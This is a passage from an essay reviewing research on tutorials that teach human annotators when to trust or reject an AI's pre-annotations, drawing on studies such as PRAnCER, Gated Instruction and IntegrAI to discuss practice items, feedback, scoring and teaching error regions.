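The clinicians' sensible searching in the first stage could result from the tutorial, but there are other plausible explanations, the simplest being clinical expertise. A clinician who knows that "carbo" means carboplatin can see that carboplatin is not on the list and decide to search without a mental model of the software. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians searched less when they expected the software to recognise the term. They had formed some idea of its abilities, but they could have got it as easily from hours of use as from the tutorial's eight snippets. Clinicians learn something about where the list falls short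 each time they search and find a better label.

Omissions are different because ordinary annotation work gives no feedback on them. An annotator who misses "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart, never learns of the mistake. In this study only the tutorial could point out omissions, so it could help most with these. Clinicians still marked fewer of the unsuggested concepts after four further snippets with feedback. They might have done even worse without the tutorial, but one this short was clearly not enough to prevent the decline.

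The tutorial's score may have been part of the problem. If the snippets resembled the notes, a trainee could accept every pre-annotation, add nothing and still find 76% of the spans and get about 65% of the labels right. That could look like a decent first attempt, even though the trainee would have found none of the concepts the software missed. Counting those concepts separately would have shown this.

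Levy and colleagues propose testing whether more rounds of feedback at the start would help people understand the software's shortcomings better. They also suggest continuing the feedback during real work, for instance by planting errors. More rounds seem worth trying, but I don't expect repetition alone to solve the omission problem, because the clinicians already believed they were checking the unmarked text. The feedback would have to show them how much of it they had missed.

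They also propose using people's early results, including those from the tutorial, to decide how much automated help each person gets. This makes sense because skill is such a poor guide, but the tutorial would need enough wrong suggestions to tell people apart. With ten wrong suggestions, someone who accepts 8% would typically accept about one, and someone who accepts 58% would accept about six. But ten would not reliably distinguish someone who accepts 10% from someone who accepts 20%, and most of the clinicians fell in that range.

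No published test of PRAnCER's tutorial seems to exist, but later research has developed other forms of onboarding. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) selects practice examples by what they should teach people about the AI, and trainees write down a lesson after each one. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) adds an opening card showing how accurate the AI and people are, and repeats the examples trainees got wrong. Both methods give people more explicit information about the AI than PRAnCER's comparison with the gold standard does, so their results can't show whether PRAnCER's simpler screen works.

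The accuracy figures for the suggestions are also out of date. When Levy and colleagues ran their study, existing systems could extract only about half of the concepts in a note fully correctly, and a current language model would probably do better. But experts are still swayed by suggestions from better software. In a 2024 study, expert annotators' agreement with a language model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Some of that increase may reflect good suggestions, but *The LLM Effect*, the paper reporting the study, concludes that the experts were anchored to the model's output. A team building a tutorial today could reuse PRAnCER's screen and its matched practice conditions, but not its examples of errors.

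## Choosing practice items and giving feedback

Trainees will treat the tutorial's answer key as the truth, so a builder has to settle the gold answers before choosing practice items, a score or the wording of feedback.

### Agreeing on the gold answers

A common method is for two people who know the rules to annotate the same items separately and then settle their differences. Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) did this in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* to check crowdworkers' annotations of how people in news sentences were connected with places, such as by birth or residence. Two of the researchers tagged 200 examples, initially agreed on 87% of them and then reconciled the rest.

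An item that two experts disagree on makes a poor practice item unless a written rule settles it. To train and test workers, Liu and colleagues picked questions that had clear answers but that people would probably get wrong if they had misunderstood the rules. They found these questions by studying workers' mistakes in a preliminary experiment. The builder of a tutorial on automated suggestions can do the same by having a few people annotate with the suggestions on, then choosing practice items from the wrong suggestions they accepted, since errors that everyone catches don't need much practice.

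Some gold answers depend on a convention that annotators can't work out from common sense. The rules in this project allowed only connections that the sentence stated. If a sentence said that someone worked in a city, marking the city as their home was an error, even if they probably lived there. The answer key for such an item needs to include the rule as well as the label.

Other items have more than one right answer. In the clinical vocabulary, "sputum" and "sputum culture" are sometimes equally good labels for the same words. Some words have only an approximate match or none. Levy and colleagues counted an annotation as correct if any label the clinician chose was in the gold standard, and they left out spans whose gold label was ambiguous. They reviewed labels missing from the gold standard without knowing who had chosen them or which suggestions that person had seen.

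Researchers can correct a gold standard after annotators have finished, but trainees get feedback from a tutorial immediately, so its answer key has to list the acceptable alternatives before the first trainee starts. A good way to collect these alternatives is to have several experts annotate the items without suggestions. The rule that any matching label counts as correct also needs a limit. The clinicians could attach several labels to one span, and a trainee who attached five labels to every span would score well without deciding which ones applied.

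A wrong gold answer does more damage in a tutorial than in a large evaluation. Suppose a tutorial has 20 suggestions, three of them wrong, and the answer key also marks a correct one as wrong. Trainees will conclude that the software fails 20% of the time instead of 15%, and one of the four errors they study will not be an error. Liu and colleagues' tutorial made workers correct every mistake before they could continue. With a faulty key, they would have to enter a wrong answer to move on. Trainees should be able to dispute an answer, and someone should review any item that several of them dispute.

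Liu and colleagues mention that large projects can use statistical methods to produce new gold questions from workers' answers. This is risky when the workers see automated suggestions, because the answers they agree on may just be the software's suggestions.

### How many failures a trainee will see

Practice texts that match the software's real error rate, like those in the clinical study, help trainees judge how often the software is right but give them few errors to learn from. If 15% of suggestions are wrong, a tutorial with 20 suggestions contains three errors on average. If the builder draws the items at random, the accuracy a trainee observes has a standard error of about 8 percentage points (√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.08). About one random set in six would contain at most one error, making the software look at least 95% accurate, and about as many would contain five or more, making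 it look at most 75% accurate.

The builder can remove this variation by choosing exactly 17 right suggestions and three wrong ones. But three errors can't cover many kinds of failure, and random sampling is a poor way to find the rarer kinds.

| Share of suggestions with this type of failure | Chance of seeing it at least once in 20 suggestions | Suggestions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
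| 15% | 96% | 19 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

A trainee who sees 20 suggestions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of meeting a failure that occurs in 2% of them. One example rarely teaches a pattern, and a trainee would need to see 313 suggestions for a 95% chance of meeting that failure at least three times. These figures assume that failures occur independently. Real failures often cluster, since a document that uses an unusual abbreviation tends to repeat it, and a trainee would then need to see even more suggestions.

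The more accurate the labelling software is, the fewer errors trainees see in a randomly chosen set of practice items. If 97% of suggestions are right, a tutorial with 20 of them has a 54% chance of containing no errors, and a trainee would have to work through 100 to see three on average. Many trainees would finish the 20-item tutorial with an accurate picture of the suggestions they had seen, but without knowing what an error looks like.

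### Practising on more failures than the software makes

The obvious remedy is to include more failures than trainees will meet in real work. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested how the mix of practice answers affects people's later work, though in a task without automated suggestions. Online workers judged whether products matched a shopper's search. A phone case, for example, was "Not Matching" for the search "iphone", because the shopper probably wanted the phone. In the test data, 83% of the results were "Not Matching".

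The researchers randomly assigned workers to five practice sets, in which the share of "Not Matching" answers ranged from 8% to 84%. Workers had to complete 20 practice results before starting. After that, they saw five more practice questions for every 20 results and got an explanation whenever they answered one wrong.

Individual workers did best when practice resembled the real data. Their average accuracy rose steadily from 69% when 8% of the practice answers were "Not Matching" to 79% when 84% were. But when the researchers combined workers' judgements by majority vote, accuracy was highest, at 87.7%, with the 47% set, compared with 85% for the 84% set.

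Le and colleagues think workers notice when one answer dominates and then miss the exceptions. A worker who answers "Not Matching" whenever they are unsure will usually be right, which helps their score. But if every worker does this, they all get the same unusual items wrong, and a majority vote can't correct those errors.

The 2.7-point difference between the combined answers is weak evidence on its own, because only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the practice stage and the researchers reported no significance test. The pass rate was also 93% with the balanced set and between 72 and 81% with the others, so the workers who continued may have differed somewhat between groups. The individual scores show more clearly that overall accuracy can be misleading. Even the best group's average was below the 83% a worker could have scored by answering "Not Matching" every time.

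Trainees who practise on suggestions at the software's real accuracy learn that accepting is nearly always right. Those who practise on equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions should be readier to reject, but they may become too suspicious. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 suggestions are right, that every right suggestion an annotator rejects ends up with a wrong label, and that every wrong one they reject gets corrected. Rejecting one percentage point more of the right suggestions then adds 8.5 wrong labels, while rejecting one point more of the wrong ones removes only 1.5. Training therefore has to improve the detection of errors by almost six points to offset each one-point rise in right suggestions rejected. The harm is smaller in practice, because annotators who reject a right label often choose it again themselves, but they still lose time.

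### Stated and observed accuracy

A builder could try to keep trainees from becoming too suspicious of the software by telling them its real accuracy. Whether this works depends on how much weight they give that figure after watching the software fail.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online participants to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Participants made each prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own. The researchers told some of them that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave others no figure. All participants saw the same model predictions. After 20 predictions, they saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

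Before that screen, participants who had heard a high figure switched to the model's answer more often. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched. After the screen, it accounted for 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. Paying people for correct answers made no significant difference in either half.

In a second experiment, when participants learned that the model had got only 55% of the first 20 predictions right, those who had heard "90%" no longer followed it significantly more than those who had heard "60%". The stated figure still mattered when the model got all 20 right. A third experiment compared more extreme claims, 50% and 90%, and the stated figure still had an effect after people learned that the model had scored 55%. The observed score also affected how often people followed the model, whichever figure they had heard. Experience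 with a model therefore weakens the effect of a stated figure but does not necessarily remove it.

A trainee who sees half of the practice suggestions fail is therefore likely to underrate software that is 85% accurate, even after hearing the true figure. Trainees may give the failures less weight if they know that someone picked the practice items because the software gets them wrong, whereas Yin and colleagues' participants had no reason to think that the first 20 predictions were unusual. But the participants saw only a total score, and a tutorial that goes through each failure may leave a stronger impression.

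Splitting the practice into two blocks avoids relying on a stated error rate alone. For example, the first block could have 12 suggestions, eight of them wrong, with two examples each of four types of failure. The other four would be right suggestions that resemble the wrong ones, because trainees who only see participles with wrong tags will learn to reject every participle tag. The instructions would say that this block concentrates on difficult cases. The second block would have 20 suggestions, three of them wrong to match the real error rate, and trainees would see the software's score for this block only. Both blocks would also need to include concepts that the software had missed.

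This design takes 32 suggestions instead of 20, and neither Le and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested it. I would still choose it over a single block of failures with a stated rate, because it ends with suggestions that are as accurate as those trainees will see at work. If there is time for only one block, it seems better to oversample failures and explain why than to use a random sample that may not contain any.

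### Scoring a practice text

The score has to reflect the mistakes that the tutorial is meant to prevent. The trainee who missed "ia" and mislabelled "dc" in "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc" might also have marked "given", which isn't a clinical concept. Four standard measures would describe that result differently.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Span recall | 4 of the 5 gold spans found | 80% |
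| Label accuracy | 3 of the 4 found spans labelled correctly | 75% |
| Total recall | 3 of the 5 gold spans found and labelled correctly | 60% |
| Span precision | 4 of the 5 marked spans are in the gold standard | 80% |

Only span precision is affected by the trainee's marking of "given". It would be 100% if the trainee had left that word unmarked and 50% if they had also marked "for", "her" and "Will", while the other three figures would stay the same in both cases. PRAnCER's score leaves out span precision, so someone who accepts every false box can get the same score as someone who rejects them all. This is a serious gap in a tutorial for pre-annotation, because the clinicians who saw wrongly placed boxes kept a third of them.

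Adding span precision would fix that problem, but the score would still not show how the trainee had used the suggestions. Suppose the software had pre-annotated "Pt" and "TNBC" correctly, labelled "dc" as discharge and put a box around "given". The trainee accepted all four and marked "carbo" without help. The results then look like this:

| What the software did | What the trainee did |
|---|---|
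| Made 2 right suggestions | Accepted both |
| Made 2 wrong suggestions | Accepted both |
| Missed 2 concepts | Found 1 |

A trainee with span recall and precision of 80% had accepted every suggestion shown. The tutorial can produce these counts automatically if it stores the suggestions with the gold answers. With so few items, the counts are also easier to interpret than percentages.

An annotator's score depends on the formula used to calculate it. In *CoRefi*, Bornstein, Cattan and Dagan (2020) used three standard formulas to score five annotators who had grouped expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "shooting" and "shot" in two reports of one crime. One annotator got 94.0 on one formula and 77.8 on another for the same work. A tutorial builder should choose the formula before setting the pass mark.

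The summary screen should probably not show the trainee's overall score next to the software's. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that people followed the model more after learning that it had outscored them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. A trainee who sees that they scored 70% and the software scored 85% could reasonably decide to accept more suggestions, including the wrong ones.

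### Whether feedback improves the work

The largest reported gains come from Gated Instruction, a training method by Liu and colleagues. Workers read a definition of each type of connection, then annotated practice sentences and were immediately told whether they were right and why. They then answered five test questions, again with feedback, and anyone who failed most of them had to leave. Later batches contained hidden test questions, and workers had to keep scoring at least 80% on the latest ten.

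An earlier research team had used ordinary crowdsourcing to annotate the same sentences. Half of the connections its workers marked were right (a precision of 0.50), and they found 70% of the connections present (a recall of 0.70). Gated Instruction raised precision to 0.77 and recall to 0.78. Adding 10,000 examples to a large set of automatically labelled training data raised a model's F1 score from 0.40 to 0.43 with the earlier labels, and to 0.47 with the new ones.

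These results are good evidence for Gated Instruction as a whole, but they can't show how much the feedback contributed. Gated Instruction also removed weak workers, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two methods.

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They assigned online workers in rotation to five kinds of training for difficult web searches that required combining several sources. Each kind used two questions, and workers then tried up to five test questions.

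| Training | Accuracy on test questions | Workers who finished everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% |
| Solving two questions without feedback | 54% | 19% |
| Solving two questions, then seeing the right answer and an expert's solution | 51% | 19% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 29% |

The second and third forms of training differ only in whether workers receive feedback, and those who received it did no better than those who didn't. Workers given feedback gained three points over workers with no training, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect was about 0.06 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.2 counts as small. Reading expert solutions had an effect of 0.25, took less time and cost less.

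Many workers dropped out, and only about a quarter of those who started the feedback condition completed even one test question, so the comparison covers only those who stayed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people learn from a correct answer just because they are shown it.

Feedback did help with one common mistake, giving an intermediate result as the final answer. On one question, this mistake accounted for 61% of the wrong answers from untrained workers and 31% of those from workers who had received feedback. The feedback group had the lowest share on all four questions where the researchers could identify the mistake. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that workers looked at what they got wrong and ignored the rest of the expert's solution, much as students do with returned homework.

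That is more encouraging for annotation than the overall result, because many suggestion errors are also specific mistakes that people repeat. Feedback could plausibly teach annotators to read the category before accepting a familiar-looking name. It seems less suited to teaching a whole way of working, such as searching a partly annotated note for missing concepts. For that, a tutorial could start with one or two worked examples before moving on to practice with feedback. In each example, an expert would go through a pre-annotated text, explain which suggestions to keep and show where to look for omissions.

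None of the workers in these studies had automated suggestions, so the studies don't show whether feedback improves people's use of suggestions. They do support feedback as a way to teach the task, although the large gains came from a package that included feedback, and feedback alone helped little.

### When the feedback should come

Feedback can come after every decision, after a short text or at the end of a session. CoRefi gives it after every decision. Trainees first perform each operation in a walk-through of the tool, then practise on real text. If they assign an expression to the wrong group, a message written for that error guides them to the right choice before they can go on. Some correct decisions also trigger a message about an important rule. The two stages took 11 minutes on average.

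Bornstein and colleagues argue that immediate responses let people understand their mistakes sooner, but their pilot did not test this. It had no comparison group, and its five annotators came from a pool that another team had already selected for ability. The researchers also spent 30 to 40 minutes per person giving manual feedback on a longer practice text. The annotators' final scores, which ranged from 83.4 to 90.5 when averaged over the three formulas, therefore reflect the selection and the manual feedback as well as the immediate responses.

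Immediate feedback suits CoRefi because the tool marks the expressions in advance and requires annotators to deal with each one before submitting their work, so they can't overlook any. In a clinical note, the platform can't detect that a trainee has missed "ia" until the trainee says the sentence is finished, so feedback on omissions has to wait until then. Short practice texts keep the wait short. Feedback after each click could also weaken the habit of checking suggestions that the tutorial is meant to build, since a trainee could accept a suggestion unchecked and wait to see whether the platform marks it wrong. For pre-annotation, feedback at the end of each short text therefore seems best.

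Waiting until the end of a session to give feedback would make it harder for trainees to remember why they accepted a particular label. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from therapist training. In the trial, 25 psychotherapy students practised conversations with simulated patients over five weeks. After each conversation, students were randomly assigned to receive AI feedback or none, and to reflect either on individual things they had said or on the session as a whole.

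Students rated the review's value for learning at 4.61 out of 7 when they reflected on the whole session without feedback. Feedback and reflection on individual remarks together raised this rating by 1.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). Feedback and reflection on the whole session together added only 0.05 points, and reflection on individual remarks without feedback had no clear effect.

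This supports making trainees work through specific mistakes, but it doesn't test item-level against session-level feedback, because the AI commented on individual remarks in both feedback conditions and only the students' reflection differed. The feedback also relied on a language model's judgement rather than gold answers, and students rated only 91 of the 171 practices. A software fault prevented some prompts for session-level reflection from appearing.

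The students' ratings also didn't match the change in their use of strong questions, the only measured skill that changed significantly. They used strong questions less in the conversation after the review they rated most highly, according to an automatic classifier. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out other techniques. Even if they were, a builder shouldn't judge feedback by how useful trainees say it was.

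### What the feedback should say

Trainees who are told only that an answer is wrong have to guess what they should have noticed. Liu and colleagues and Le and colleagues both gave reasons with their corrections, though neither group compared this with giving corrections alone. In the web search study, the feedback included a full expert solution, which workers apparently didn't study. A sentence or two about the particular mistake is probably more useful than a full explanation of the right method. Le and colleagues expected many workers to skip the instructions and consult them only after an error, so the feedback message is a good place to link to the relevant rule.

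The reason should name the clue the trainee could have used. For "dc", the message could be: "The software suggested discharge from hospital. The sentence before is about giving a drug, so 'dc' means stopping it." Trainees can look for the same kind of clue with other abbreviations. CoRefi's method of writing a message in advance for each likely error works well here, because the builder already knows which wrong suggestions the practice text contains.

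The example also shows the trainee that the mistake started with the software. PRAnCER's tutorial leaves this out, and no study described here tested whether it helps, but there is a good argument for including it. Doroudi and colleagues cite a theory by Kluger and DeNisi that people change their behaviour only where feedback draws their attention to a gap. Telling a trainee "You accepted a wrong suggestion for 'dc'", rather than "Your label for 'dc' is wrong", draws their attention to how they check suggestions instead of to medical abbreviations. For someone who knows the abbreviation, the checking is more likely to be the problem.

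The platform can choose the right message by comparing the trainee's answer with both the suggestion and the gold answer. The trainee may have accepted a wrong suggestion, changed a correct one to a wrong label, missed something the software hadn't marked, or made an unrelated mistake. Feedback should report wrongly changed suggestions as clearly as wrongly accepted ones, especially in a block where many suggestions are wrong, because trainees might otherwise learn to reject too many suggestions. When a trainee rejects a wrong suggestion but picks another wrong label, the message should confirm that rejecting it was right before correcting the label.

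Trainees may absorb a correction better if they have to act on it. Liu and colleagues required workers to fix their mistakes before going on. Doroudi and colleagues propose asking people how the expert's approach differed from their own, but did not test this. The therapy students compared their own words with the AI's version and then wrote a revision. Of 17 such responses, 10 blended the two versions, five copied the AI's and two kept the original. This exercise suits items with several defensible answers. When only one label is right, asking trainees which clue they missed would be more useful than asking for a compromise.

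### Pass marks and repeated practice

An annotator can get a high overall score by accepting every suggestion, so the tutorial's builder needs separate pass marks for right suggestions, wrong suggestions and concepts the software missed.

Three wrong suggestions are too few for a useful pass mark. If trainees must reject at least two of the three, a careful trainee who rejects 80% of wrong suggestions will pass 90% of the time, but a careless one who rejects half will still pass 50% of the time. With eight wrong suggestions, as in the first of the two blocks above, and a pass mark of six, the careful trainee would pass 80% of the time and the careless one 14%. A separate pass mark for right suggestions would stop trainees from passing by rejecting everything.

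Short tests misjudge many people. Liu and colleagues required 80% accuracy on the latest ten test questions. Under that rule, someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing any one check, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing it. A builder who can't add more items should give people who narrowly fail more practice rather than dismiss them. Before blocking anyone, Le and colleagues warned workers whose accuracy was too low and told them to reread the instructions.

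Repeated attempts also make the test easier to pass by luck. The careless trainee with a 14% chance of passing has a 37% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The chance is higher if the attempts reuse the same items, because people remember the answers. A second round should therefore use new texts with the same types of failure, including more of the types the trainee missed. Le and colleagues similarly suggested giving workers more examples like the ones they had got wrong, but left this for later research.

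Longer training can also put off workers who are free to leave. In Doroudi and colleagues' pilot, some workers thought it unreasonable to have to read three expert examples before starting, so the researchers settled on two. Staff annotators or clinicians who will spend weeks on a project can reasonably do more. For them, the builder could keep adding short practice texts until the trainee catches most of the wrong suggestions and finds most of the unmarked concepts in two new texts in a row.

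## Teaching where the suggestions fail

A trainee who has corrected one wrong suggestion still has to work out which others to doubt. After learning that "dc" meant stopping a drug and not discharge, the trainee could conclude that the software is unreliable on "dc", on abbreviations with several meanings, on all abbreviations or on sentences about drugs. A conclusion that is too narrow will help the trainee catch few other errors, and one that is too broad will lead them to recheck labels the software gets right, such as the one for "TNBC".

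The tutorial therefore has to teach annotators about an error region, which is a describable group of items on which the software is wrong unusually often. It also has to show them where the region ends.

### A model of how people learn when to rely on software

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag asked which small set of examples would best teach people when to rely on an AI. To calculate an answer, they needed a model of how people decide and how examples change their decisions.

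In their model, a person sees an item Z and receives a message A from the AI, such as a suggested label. The person follows a rule r(Z, A), which equals 1 if they use the AI's answer and 0 if they answer themselves. This rule represents the person's mental model of the AI. The model assumes the person is an expert whose skill at the task stays the same, so teaching changes only the rule.

People in this model judge new items by their similarity to examples they remember. Each teaching example has a boundary and a decision about whether to use the AI. If a new item is similar enough to fall inside the boundary, the person applies the example's decision. If the item falls inside several boundaries, the person goes with the majority, giving more weight to the more similar examples. If it falls inside none, the person does what they did before the training, such as using the AI whenever they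 feel unsure.

Whether an annotator should use the AI's suggestion for an item depends on both the annotator and the AI. The researchers compare the expected loss of each, and the annotator should use the suggestion if their own expected loss is at least as large as the AI's. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the annotator should use the suggestion whenever they are at least as likely as the AI to be wrong. AI errors that the annotator would also make alone are therefore no reason to reject the suggestion.

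A greedy algorithm then chooses the examples. It starts with none, tries every available item with every possible boundary, and adds the pair that most reduces the simulated person's total loss. It repeats this until it has enough examples. The builder can also require a minimum share of the items inside each boundary to have the same best decision.

If that share is 100%, the researchers can prove how well the algorithm does:

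loss with the chosen examples ≤ (1 − 1/e) × loss with the best possible examples + (1/e) × loss without teaching

The chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would, since 1/e is about 0.37. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an example can only become less useful when others already cover nearby items. Returns diminish only if regions are consistent, so that overlapping examples never call for opposite decisions. The proof also assumes that people learn exactly the intended boundary. Real error regions are usually mixed. If the software mislabels half of a group of abbreviations, no consistent region contains all of them, so the guarantee does not apply to a lesson about the whole group.

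### Two error regions worked by hand

Suppose there are 20 suggested labels to choose examples from. Six are for ambiguous abbreviations and four are for rare diseases, and all ten of these are wrong. The other ten are for common terms and are right. The trainee starts out accepting every suggestion. When they ignore a suggestion and look for a label themselves, they get it wrong a quarter of the time.

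The trainee should accept a suggestion when it is right, since doing so causes no errors. When it is wrong, they should work alone, which causes 0.25 errors on average instead of the 1 caused by accepting it. The table shows how many errors to expect as the algorithm adds examples.

| Examples taught | Six abbreviations | Four rare diseases | Ten common terms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
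| None | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| One abbreviation | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 5.5 |
| One abbreviation and one rare disease | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The algorithm starts with an abbreviation because that prevents 4.5 errors, while a rare disease would prevent only 3. It adds the rare disease next, and a third example would prevent no more errors. The guarantee limits the total to about 5.3 errors (0.63 × 2.5 + 0.37 × 10), and the algorithm's total is well below that.

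These figures assume that the trainee applies each lesson to exactly the cases it covers. If they apply the abbreviation lesson to only three of the six abbreviations, the total after the first example is 7.75 instead of 5.5. If they apply it to all six and to two common terms, the total is 6. A slightly broad rule does less harm here than one that is too narrow, because missing a wrong suggestion adds more to the total than needlessly checking a right one. This would change if the neighbouring group of right suggestions were much larger.

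If the trainee would also mislabel all four rare diseases when working alone, the second lesson would not help, so the algorithm would leave it out. An annotation project could still teach people to pass such items to a specialist, but the model does not include that option.

To use this method, a builder needs to know where people make mistakes without the software. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag simulated people who were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. After 30 teaching examples, the simulated people were 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. The gap was similar, at 6.9 points, when the algorithm had no data on when they would normally rely on the AI. It grew to 13.5 points when the algorithm had no data on how often they were wrong on different kinds of item, close to the 16.7 points without teaching. A rough estimate of people's error rates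 was enough, which suggests that a small trial with the suggestions switched off would be worthwhile.

### Test, feedback, contrast and a written rule

The researchers teach each chosen example in four steps. The learner answers the question, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on the AI. Next, the learner sees two contrasting examples, one just inside the region's boundary and one just outside it, along with words typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes a rule describing the region and whether to rely on the AI there.

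PRAnCER's tutorial has only the test and the feedback. To add the other steps for "dc", a builder could show "pt" as the example inside the region and "TNBC" as the example outside. All three are abbreviations, but only "dc" and "pt" have several meanings. This contrast should lead trainees to refine "unreliable on abbreviations" into the more useful "unreliable on abbreviations with several meanings".

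The researchers tested their method on 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could type an answer or press a button to let the AI answer for them. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of 50. The first group learned from nine teaching examples using the four steps. The second group answered nine practice questions, got feedback and wrote lessons, but saw highlighted words instead of contrasting examples and descriptions of regions. This group then looked at nine more highlighted examples. The third group had no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 test questions without feedback.

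The experiment used a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first examined a leading question-answering system but found only a few small groups of questions on which it did worse, such as those about what two people had in common. Participants therefore saw a much clearer pattern of errors than they would have seen with that system.

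The scores below measure how many words an answer shared with the correct one, on an F1 scale from 0 to 100.

| | Four-step teaching | Highlighted words | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| When workers used the AI's answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| When workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

The overall scores have 95% confidence intervals of about ±3.4, so the taught and untaught groups did equally well. But only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which let them check it against the passage. Teaching may have made up for not seeing the answer, or perhaps neither teaching nor seeing the answer made much difference. A group with no teaching and no visible answer would have helped settle this. For annotation, the useful comparison would be between taught and untaught people who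 can all see the suggestions.

Workers given the four-step teaching scored ten points higher than the untaught group when they answered for themselves. Extra practice probably doesn't explain this, since the group shown highlighted words had also practised and did no better than the untaught workers. But the taught workers were poor at choosing when to use the AI. They scored 50.7% on the questions where they used its answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so using it at random would have scored 46.7% on average.

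### Learning a rule and applying it

Of the 50 workers who received the four-step teaching, 25 wrote accurate lessons, such as that the AI was bad at questions about plants. Another 14 wrote about the wrong feature or made the rule too broad or narrow. One of them decided that the AI struggled with "multi-faceted questions about continental species". The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Of the 50 workers who saw highlighted words, only 14 wrote accurate lessons. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so this difference is reasonable evidence that contrasting examples and descriptions of regions help people find the rule.

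Those who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. This doesn't show that the lessons improved their scores, because people weren't randomly assigned to write accurate ones. Careful readers are more likely both to find the rule and to answer the questions correctly.

The detailed scores fit that explanation. Workers with accurate lessons led by 13 points when they answered for themselves, but by only about three when they used the AI's answer. If the lead had come from knowing the rule, they should have been much better at choosing when to use the AI, which was never wrong on its good topics. But they scored only 53.4 when they used the AI's answer, even though their own rules were on the screen throughout the test. A tutorial should therefore have trainees apply a rule to new items, including some just outside the region, before the rule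 counts as learned.

### IntegrAI and ready-made rules

Only half of the learners had found the right rules, so a later project led by Mozannar supplied the rules. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* presents IntegrAI, a method that finds error regions, describes them in words and teaches them.

For one task, detecting traffic lights in blurred photographs, the researchers first recorded how well 25 people did with and without an AI. They used the resulting data on 400 images to predict how people would behave on the rest. IntegrAI then placed the images in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, and searched for regions where telling people to use or ignore the AI would most improve on what they already did. Each region had to stay within size limits, contain mostly images with the same best decision, and bring a minimum gain.

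IntegrAI describes a region by giving a language model captions of 15 items inside it and five outside. It then searches for an outside item that fits the description well and an inside item that fits it badly, adds both as counterexamples and prompts the model for a better description. One region contained highways at night without cars. The first description did not mention the absence of cars because captions include cars only when they are present. After IntegrAI added a busy street as a counterexample, the model described the highway as clear.

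The method was less successful at finding the right regions. In simulations where the researchers knew the true regions, IntegrAI scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The other methods they tried mostly scored lower.

Training begins with a human-AI card, which lists the AI's inputs, outputs and training data, and the accuracy of both the AI and people. The card for the traffic-light task listed overall accuracy as 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four and 86% on those with none. These figures are hard to use because the participants were trying to find out whether there were any traffic lights. An annotation card should describe error regions by features that annotators can see before they know the answer.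 For example, it can say that the AI is unreliable on "dc", but "unreliable when 'dc' means stopping a drug" would require annotators to know the meaning already.

The lessons come after the card. Participants label one example from each region, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then see the rule with more examples from that region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

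The researchers tested the method on traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. For each question, participants saw an answer and a one-sentence explanation from the language model GPT-3.5. In the traffic-light test, each experimental group had 50 people, who labelled 20 images per condition. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard errors.

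| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 |
| People alone | 78.5 ± 1.7 | 52.8 ± 2.2 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 ± 1.4 | 75.0 ± 1.7 |
| People with AI, practice and feedback only | 80.4 ± 1.4 | Not tested |
| People with AI, full lessons | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 74.4 ± 1.7 |
| People with AI, advice during the task but no lessons | 81.4 ± 1.8 | 69.8 ± 1.8 |
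| People with AI, full lessons and advice during the task | 79.9 ± 1.4 | 73.7 ± 1.8 |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5.2%. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.1 points. Everyone who worked with the AI had seen the card, so the card can't explain the gain.

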